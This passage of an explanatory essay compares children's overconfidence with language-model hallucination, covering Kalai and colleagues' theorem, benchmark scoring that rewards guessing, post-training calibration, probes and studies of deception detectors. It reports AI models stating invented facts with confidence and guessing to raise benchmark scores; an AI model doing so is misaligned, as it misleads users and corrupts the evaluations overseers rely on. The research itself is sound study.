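Hu and colleagues repeated the original study with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same apparent advantage. As in the example, the highly overconfident group started with lower recall, and the two groups did equally well later. The advantage also appeared in data from simulated children whose confidence had no effect on their learning.

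They then changed children's confidence directly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes how 64 children wore a device that supposedly measured their memory from their brain activity. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that their memory was excellent and the other half that it was poor. This affected the children's confidence but not how their recall changed during the task. When the researchers sorted the same children by the 2007 method, the false advantage came back.

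The experiment removes the main evidence that overconfidence improves children's memory performance. It doesn't rule out every benefit, since an hour or so of false praise can't show whether confident children take up more activities over several years. The experiment was also too small to exclude a slight effect.

A related argument is that young children benefit from trying many things, including unlikely ones. *Developmental changes in exploration resemble stochastic optimization* (Giron, Ciranka and colleagues, 2023) compares growing up to a search method in computing that starts by trying many different options, including poor ones, and gradually becomes more selective. In the study, 281 participants aged 5 to 55 looked for rewards on a grid of 64 tiles. They had 25 choices, could revisit tiles, and could use the reward on one tile to predict those on neighbouring tiles, which were similar.

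The model that best described people's choices gave each tile a value:

value = expected reward + β × uncertainty

A person with a high β is more willing to try a tile because she doesn't know what it will give. The model also measured how random a person's choices were and how far she generalised from one tile to others. Both β and randomness fell steeply until about age eight or nine, then levelled off, while generalisation increased until about thirteen.

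The youngest children explored more tiles than older participants but found smaller rewards. The average reward of five- to eight-year-olds fell in the later choices as they kept trying new tiles instead of returning to good ones. Giron and colleagues argue that this doesn't make young children maladapted, because childhood prepares people for the world in general and not for one game. This is plausible, and they cite other work in which children learned unusual causal relationships that adults tend to miss, but their experiment didn't measure long-term benefits.

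Even if wide exploration is useful, it doesn't require unsupported claims. A child can try an unlikely tile, or an unlikely idea, without telling anyone it is right. Overconfidence might make her explore less, since a child who is sure of an answer has less reason to look for a better one. Among the children who disagreed with the expert in Langenhoff's second experiment, those who remained more confident spent less time searching.

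### Which explanations fit together

Weak monitoring, a wish to comply and badly aimed feedback can all slow this learning at once, and they probably reinforce one another. A five-year-old mistakes thinking of an answer for knowing it, gives the answer because an adult has asked, and often hears that she is right. Piaget's explanation also fits, because someone who argues with her is likely to ask for her reasons, while a parent who only says "right" or "wrong" does not.

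The main disagreement is over how much of the timing depends on brain maturation. If late maturation accounts for most of it, more argument and better feedback would make little difference before about six. The effects of training suggest they could make some difference, but no researcher in these studies gave children better feedback for years to see how early they could learn. Bjorklund's argument has the weakest evidence. It is compatible with slow maturation, but in his account the delay is an advantage, while in the others it is a limitation or a failure of teaching.

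If children learn this slowly because their frontal lobes mature late, or because they benefit from a long and protected childhood, then the slowness is tied to the way human brains grow. Eagerness to please adults is also part of human social life, although another kind of learner could develop a similar habit if it depended on a questioner's approval. The problem with feedback is much more general, because any learner that gains from right answers and gains nothing from "I don't know" has a reason to guess, unless wrong answers are penalized enough. Piaget's explanation could also apply to any learner that produces ideas easily and seldom has to defend them.

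## Why language models state things they have no basis for

Pretraining leaves a language model with a tendency to invent facts, and the tests developers use afterwards give them little reason to remove it. Kalai and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025 and revised it for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of them were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They support their account of pretraining with a mathematical proof, but their explanation of why later training doesn't fix the problem is an argument about incentives, which is easier to dispute.

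### Generating and classifying

Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to a large body of text, and nothing in that text marks statements as true or false. A model can learn falsehoods from text that contains them, but Kalai and colleagues asked whether it would still make errors if everything in the text were true.

This is harder to prove than it sounds, because some models never make errors, such as one that only says "I don't know" or one that only repeats true training text word for word. But both do badly at pretraining, which rewards a model for matching the whole range of text that people write, including text it hasn't seen.

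The proof compares generating valid statements with the apparently easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues turn any language model into a classifier and give it a test. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text. The other half consists of plausible errors, all equally likely. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Their result, which is Corollary 1 in the 2025 paper and Theorem 1 in *Nature*, is:

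error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements. There are usually far more ways to be wrong than right, so |V|/|E| is usually small.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability that those statements have in real text.

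The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, that error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often. If it rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. A calibrated model gives low-rated statements about as much total probability as they have in real text. Valid statements can account for only a little of that total, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so the rest must come from errors.

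Suppose a model has to state the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training text. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier is right about the 364 wrong dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The model's error rate must therefore be at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 363/364. Its actual error rate is 364/365, barely above this minimum.

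Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training that keeps improving the predictions should remove most of the gap.

### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that they can learn from other words, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that calibrated models must make errors about arbitrary facts like these. Later work extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

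A method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much of something one has not yet seen helps predict how often a language model will get facts wrong. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday statements will probably concern people the text never covered. The model can't do better than chance on those, so one should expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining.

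The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* makes the argument precise. The training text contains no information about the missing dates, so we can imagine someone choosing them at random after training has finished. No method of learning could have prepared the model for them. With at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

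Here *N* is the number of training statements, |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), and *s* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *N*. *s* is a share of statements rather than of people, since a celebrity whose birthday appears a thousand times counts a thousand times in *N*.

The guaranteed minimum error rate is well below 20% unless there is a lot of data. For a perfectly calibrated model with *s* at 20%, the minimum is about 18% with a hundred million birthday statements, but only about 8% with one million. A model that memorised every date it had seen and spread its guesses evenly over the rest would have an error rate very close to *s*. So for a calibrated model with plenty of data, the share of facts seen once is roughly the lowest achievable error rate.

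Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination. The relationship also fits the fact that models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, since capitals appear many times in the training text. But models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned several times online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models may store this information less well than a simple database of titles would.

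A poor fit between model and task can also cause errors, even when no information is missing. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Models process text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

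In the 2024 paper, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a statement counts as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents that the training text comes from, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it stated something true that Wikipedia leaves out. The later papers instead divide statements into valid ones and errors. They assume that the training text is all true, so an error can't have any basis in it. The minimum error rate is therefore also a minimum rate of unsupported claims.

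### Why a model need not make errors

A model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. The model in the unknown-birthday example would make no errors if it always said "I don't know". If real text about this person always gives the date, "I don't know" has a probability of one in the model and zero in the text, so δ is 1. This cancels the misclassification term and lowers the minimum error rate to zero.

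"Calibration" here means that a model produces things about as often as they appear in human writing, not that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer would be badly calibrated in this sense, but it could still report its confidence accurately.

The theorem therefore explains why a model makes errors while its developers are only fitting it to text, but it doesn't show that a finished chatbot must make them. Vempala said in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The 2025 paper gives the example of a system that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

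*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. They count any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, which presumably includes "I don't know". Their result therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but not that models must make unsupported claims.

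### Why guessing survives later training

Developers have had many chances to train this habit out of their models but have only partly succeeded. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most *benchmarks*, the standard sets of questions used to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a guess never lowers the score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right one time in 365. Students should guess for the same reason on an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, although people also learn outside school that bluffing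 has bad consequences.

Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a fair reply with some factual errors can get 5 or 6, but one that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets only 3 or 4. "I don't know" could therefore score below an answer containing made-up facts. Letting models search the web reduces the number of unknown answers but doesn't change the incentive, because a guess still has a better chance of scoring well than "I don't know" whenever the search fails.

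In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Response | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, even though it makes almost three times as many errors as the newer model. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly half for the newer model.

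A later run suggests that the newer model had no less knowledge than o4-mini. With the ordinary questions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. When the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess, it got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini under the same instructions, and 76.7% wrong. Guessing instead of abstaining raised its accuracy by about six percentage points and its error rate by about 56, so about 90% of the additional answers were wrong.

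### Penalties for wrong answers

The obvious remedy is to take points away for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L*, a guess with probability *p* of being right is worth on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make a model answer only when it is more than *t* confident, the penalty should therefore be *t*/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but this is a slip.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and one with a 90% chance is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The average value of an answer under four different penalties is:

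| Chance of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the newer model in OpenAI's original comparison would score −0.04 and the older one −0.51. Both scores are below zero, so even the newer, more cautious model would have done slightly better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

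Some American and Indian entrance exams have used penalties of this kind, and children in Roebers's experiments similarly lost tokens for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, because the right level of caution depends on the situation, and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in its prompt. They also want to change the benchmarks that developers already care about, since those could easily outweigh a separate hallucination test. Other researchers have used similar scores as training rewards, for example in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

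Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safety measure on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, to show how scoring affects its appeal. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its answers were inconsistent. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the measure. But it raised every model's score when errors carried a penalty of 1.

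When the question stated the penalty for errors, the safety measure helped at every penalty level, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because it came from a different procedure. Because the instructions there ruled out abstaining, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. Without the safety measure, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, even though the question stated it.

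### Whether benchmarks are to blame

None of this shows directly that benchmark scores cause models to guess. OpenAI's post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The argument is that they influence developers, who choose data, designs and training methods that score well. This is plausible, but the *Nature* paper doesn't report a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because of its scores. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its accuracy on SimpleQA was two points lower than its predecessor's, so developers can evidently resist the incentive, at least when the difference is that small.

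The habit might also survive because factual claims are hard to check during training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, points out that a computer can quickly check whether a program passes its tests, but checking a claim about a historical figure takes an expert or a web search. This is too slow and expensive for training that needs huge numbers of rewards. If Goodfire is right, changing the scoring rule on benchmarks would help less than one might hope, because developers would still lack a fast, inexpensive way to tell which claims to penalize.

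### Whether human preferences matter more

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, blames these unfounded statements on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the second model rates highly. DeVilling argues that people tend to choose polished and complete replies over those that admit uncertainty, so the language model learns to sound sure. In one of his examples, a chatbot says it is 3:47 pm in Tokyo, then apologises when the user points out that it has no access to a clock.

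DeVilling's paper is a philosophical essay with no experiment, and the example doesn't show where the chatbot's habit came from, since a model fresh from pretraining might also make up a time. However, the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues cites studies in which training on human preferences reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can often recognise a conspiracy theory but have no easy way to recognise an invented birthday, so human feedback could plausibly reduce the first kind of error while encouraging the second.

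The two explanations can both be true. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats benchmark scoring and raters' preference for confident answers as joint causes.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) provides better evidence about post-training. It compared five models before and after post-training on about 22,000 factual questions. An error counted as highly confident if the model gave its wrong answer an average probability of at least 95% per word or word piece. Before post-training, each model made between 38 and 104 such errors. Afterwards, each made between 560 and 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many.

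The increase is partly because post-training made the models more confident in general, including when they were right. A fairer measure is the share of highly confident answers that were wrong. Based on the published counts, this share rose from about 3–4% before post-training to between 11% and 26% afterwards. This increase is smaller, but still serious for anyone who uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

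Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat format was responsible, by giving three of the post-trained models the same plain prompts as their pretrained versions. The post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many highly confident errors as the pretrained ones. But removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. These figures don't really support the researchers' conclusion that changes to the models themselves explain most of the increase.

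Huang and colleagues' strongest evidence that training on preferences contributes to confident errors is an experiment in which they changed the training. The standard method keeps widening the gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, without limit. When they capped this gap in Mistral-7B, highly confident errors fell by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

This doesn't quite support DeVilling, though, because a method that widens the gap without limit could produce overconfidence even if raters didn't prefer confident answers. It also doesn't rule out the influence of benchmarks, which may be why developers chose these methods. The five models were also fairly small, and the largest commercial models might behave differently.

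### Errors when the facts are available

Language models can give false answers even when they can state the relevant facts correctly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families on 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted both, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When the models had only the two names to choose from, between 2.5% and 37% of their answers were wrong, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately.

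Hu and colleagues think that a common association can outweigh the detail that matters. In their example, someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, even though the car has to be there too. On 500 similar everyday questions, the four models they tested each made between 18 and 182 mistakes.

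They also offer a mathematical model of these errors, but it assumes that the details of the question don't change which of the two competing associations the language model favours. Given that assumption, the result that the more common association prevails is unsurprising. The experiments are more convincing than the theory, but the researchers designed the questions to cause these errors, so the error rates don't show how often the errors happen in ordinary use.

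The theorem of Kalai and colleagues is compatible with these mistakes, since it covers errors caused by poor models as well as by missing facts. But these mistakes may be harder to remove with penalties. A model that has never come across a person's birthday gives many dates similar probabilities, which is a sign that it should abstain. A model that follows a strong but irrelevant association may have no such sign, and would then give its wrong answer however heavily the error was penalized.

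## Whether language models can tell what they do not know

A language model that has never come across someone's birthday might still be able to detect that it lacks the date. Researchers look for signs of this in three places, which don't always agree:

- Internal signals: patterns of activity inside the model that differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.
- Output probability: how likely the model makes its answer when it generates the words.
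- Stated confidence: what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I'm 90% sure". This is just more generated text, and nothing forces it to match the other two.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested a model on judging whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. It measured how well different signals separated valid from invalid conclusions using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A simple classifier reading the model's internal activity scored 0.96. The difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" scored 0.887, but the model's actual answers lost much of the information in that difference. This can happen if a model leans towards "yes" on nearly everything, only less strongly when the conclusion is invalid.

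### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To calculate it, one sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose a model gives ten answers:

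| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 25 points |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 20 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.1 × 20 = 27 percentage points, or 0.27. The model's average confidence is 67% and it gets 60% right, so overall it looks only slightly overconfident. The ECE is much larger because underconfidence in one group doesn't cancel overconfidence in another.

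A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If this model had given every answer 60% confidence, for example, its ECE would be zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the ten answers in the table, it is 0.56, barely better than chance.

### Before and after post-training

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "I know". The models did this fairly well on the kinds of questions they had trained on, but were less well calibrated on new kinds of tasks.

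OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's expected calibration error was 0.007, so its probabilities were off by less than one percentage point on average. After post-training, the error was 0.074. Kalai and colleagues reprint these results to support their argument that pretraining tends to produce calibrated models.

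An error of seven points is fairly small, and the comparison covers only the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the answer choices. It doesn't show whether post-training also damaged the internal signals, or how well the model could have expressed its confidence in words. But Huang and colleagues found a similar deterioration in five smaller models, so the problem is probably not unique to GPT-4.

### The "can't answer" circuit

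Post-training can also give a model a mechanism for declining to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced part of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which become active for a recognisable idea, such as a particular person or a type of request. They used the copy to identify which features affected an answer, then checked the results by turning those features up or down in the real model.

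Haiku completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. In a conversation with a user, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" ones, and the model answers "Basketball".

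Changing the features had roughly the expected effects. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned these features down for Jordan, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the particular fact isn't. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it said it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features, and Haiku declined to answer when the researchers suppressed these strongly enough. It seems to have treated familiarity with Karpathy's name as knowledge of his papers, much as five-year-olds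 treat an answer that comes easily to mind as something they know.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had already found internal signals for whether a model recognises an athlete or a film, and had used them to make a model refuse questions. So there is good evidence that recognition affects whether a model answers. It is less clear how much of the mechanism Lindsey and colleagues have found. They had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and turning up the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

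### Reading correctness from internal activity

Training a *linear probe* takes less computation. The probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, with weights chosen to separate, for example, right answers from wrong ones. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) applied probes after the model had read a question but before it had written anything. Probes trained on trivia also predicted which answers would be right on other sets of factual questions, and they did so more accurately than the models' stated confidence. Whether a model replied "I don't know" correlated strongly with the probe's score, so the models were making at least some use of the same information.

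A probe might only be detecting the wording of difficult questions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) checked for this in a related experiment, where models could revise their first answer. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer had an AUROC of 0.585 for predicting whether the second answer would be right, so wording can't explain much.

Long reasoning makes the signal harder to read. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe scored 0.64 on one open model with its reasoning set to high, while a more flexible probe scored 0.76. The model evidently still held some information that the linear probe could no longer detect.

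*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues, though, that these probes mostly detect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. For example, a model that has learned a lot about Barack Obama may say he was born in Chicago, because his name often appears near that city's. This error comes from the same sort of process as a correct answer, unlike the error of a model that says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when it has learned nothing about her.

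To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave two small open models 12,293 factual sentences to complete. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They counted an error as based on an association if this change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Llama-3-8B made 7,381 errors without a strong association and 1,406 with one. The best probe distinguished errors without a strong association from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but its AUROC was only 0.69 for errors with one. For errors with a strong association, the model's output probability had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing.

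The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since many correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers. But the difference in detection is large, and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. The pattern also fits what Hu, Tong and colleagues found, that models confuse similar scientists even when they can state the facts that distinguish them. An internal signal that works well for unfamiliar people's birthdays may therefore miss many mistakes about famous people.

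### Whether models know they are making things up

The 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* makes the stronger claim that models activate features related to deception while they hallucinate. The post stops short of calling hallucinations lies, because the model has no better answer to hide. On this view, the model makes its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong.

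The claim is probably based on *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). An earlier post on the same blog, *The Road To Honest AI*, cites that study and says a model's internal pattern for honesty goes down "whenever" the model hallucinates.

Zou and colleagues gave chat models true statements, with instructions to be either honest or dishonest, and looked for a pattern of activity that separated the two conditions. The pattern they found identified the condition in over 90% of new examples. They then used it to build a lie detector that scores each word, and report that it picked up hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods. They don't say how often it did so, and they leave a fuller evaluation to future research, so their results don't show that the detector picks up every hallucination.

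It doesn't show that the detector was responding to deception either. The detector also flagged phrases in which the model was only discussing the consequences of lying. In another example, the model played a student who truthfully admits to getting a D− on an exam. The model gave the grade D a probability of 39.8% and C a probability of 37.3%, which Zou and colleagues interpret as a sign of possible dishonesty. But a model also splits its probability between answers when it doesn't know which is right, so a detector that reacts to such splits could flag an honest guess.

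Later work gives more reason for doubt. One of the deception detectors in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) flagged nearly every "I do not know", whether or not the model knew the answer. *Rift* (2026) reports a signal that seems to respond to a conflict between what a model says and what it knows, rather than to error itself. If that's right, the signal shouldn't appear when a model invents a birthday it doesn't know. Even this signal failed to distinguish deception from uncertainty in the smallest model when the researchers had no matched honest answer for comparison.

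Another experiment changed the deception features directly. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44 on a test of truthfulness with these features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up. So the features can affect whether a model gives true answers, but we can't tell from this whether they are normally active when a model makes something up.

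A disagreement between a probe and a model's output isn't good evidence of lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes often do better than outputs because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers. To test whether a detector picks up deception, researchers would need to compare invented answers with correct answers that the model was equally unsure of. If the detector flagged both equally, it would be measuring uncertainty. The model would then have some sign that it was guessing, but this wouldn't show that it was trying to mislead anyone.

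### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

Recent models differ a great deal in how well they state their confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about documents, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the results for answers given with at least 90% confidence:

| Model | Evidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Right |
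|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | Easy to find | 97 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Buried | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Easy to find | 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |

When the evidence was easy to find, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence for all 123 of its answers, so its confidence did little to help identify the 21 wrong ones. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated at the top of the scale, but when its confidence was 80–89%, it was right only 65% of the time. Across all confidence levels, the published figures give an expected calibration error of about 0.05 for Fable 5 and 0.16 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5's error roughly doubled when the evidence was buried.

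These questions test how well a model judges its reading of a document, which may differ from how well it judges its memory. Both companies have since released newer models.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 somewhat older models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some of the questions were impossible to answer without special information. One of these asked the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On such questions, the models tended to state a confidence of 25%, which is what someone with no information should say. They were right more often than that, perhaps because some of the wrong options were easy to rule out.

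The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The average is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. Picking at random and always saying 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than the random strategy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367, mostly because it was badly overconfident about physical puzzles and the exact wording of books.

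The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place even though it was underconfident in all four question categories.

Models also have some ability to judge whether they can solve much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. It then tried 87 of them, and its estimates ranked the problems it settled above the others with an AUROC of 0.714. This is a fairly demanding test, because the model had already left out the problems it expected to fail on.

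### Missing facts and facts the model fails to retrieve

A model can give a wrong answer because it never learned a fact or because it fails to retrieve one it learned. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these causes by asking two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the same trivia questions in different words and with different settings. Of the questions the models first got wrong, they answered 62% correctly at least once and 36% incorrectly every time. On the remaining 2%, they never answered correctly but sometimes expressed uncertainty.

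Kim and colleagues treat the 36% as an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible, because more rephrasings might recover more answers. But a model can get an answer right by luck. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of being right, ten attempts will produce at least one right answer 65% of the time. The models answered the typical "recovered" question correctly on only 13% to 17% of rephrasings, depending on the model, so some of the 62% may be lucky guesses.

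The researchers then added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of questions that the models got confidently wrong every time fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So the models had some tendency to admit ignorance on most of the questions they could never get right, but they rarely showed it without the instruction. But a single admission was enough to move a question into the uncertain group, so the models may still have answered most of the time. The instruction also couldn't reduce the share of recoverable errors, because a single right answer put a question in that group even if every other reply was "I don't know".

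Larger models store many more facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually supply it when given the preceding text of the article. To count as knowing the fact, a model also had to answer four questions about it, two in reverse. For example, it had to say where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

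GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed the test of knowing on 26–34% of them when they answered without first reasoning. Reasoning reduced this to 11–12%. GPT-5.2 had stored over 70% of the facts it failed on. Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles, but without reasoning it could retrieve only 63.3% of those, compared with 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-read articles.

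These figures probably understate how often models lack knowledge in ordinary use, because Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent and the preceding text may have helped a model guess some of them. However, the test of knowledge is strict, since a model fails if it usually gets even one of the four questions wrong.

How often a model lacks the knowledge it needs depends heavily on the model and the question. Missing knowledge is probably the main cause of error for small models and obscure subjects. In Cheang's experiment, about 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors involved no strong association with the subject, although the model may have stored some of those facts but been unable to recall them. For the largest models and facts on Wikipedia, missing knowledge seems to cause less than a third of failures.

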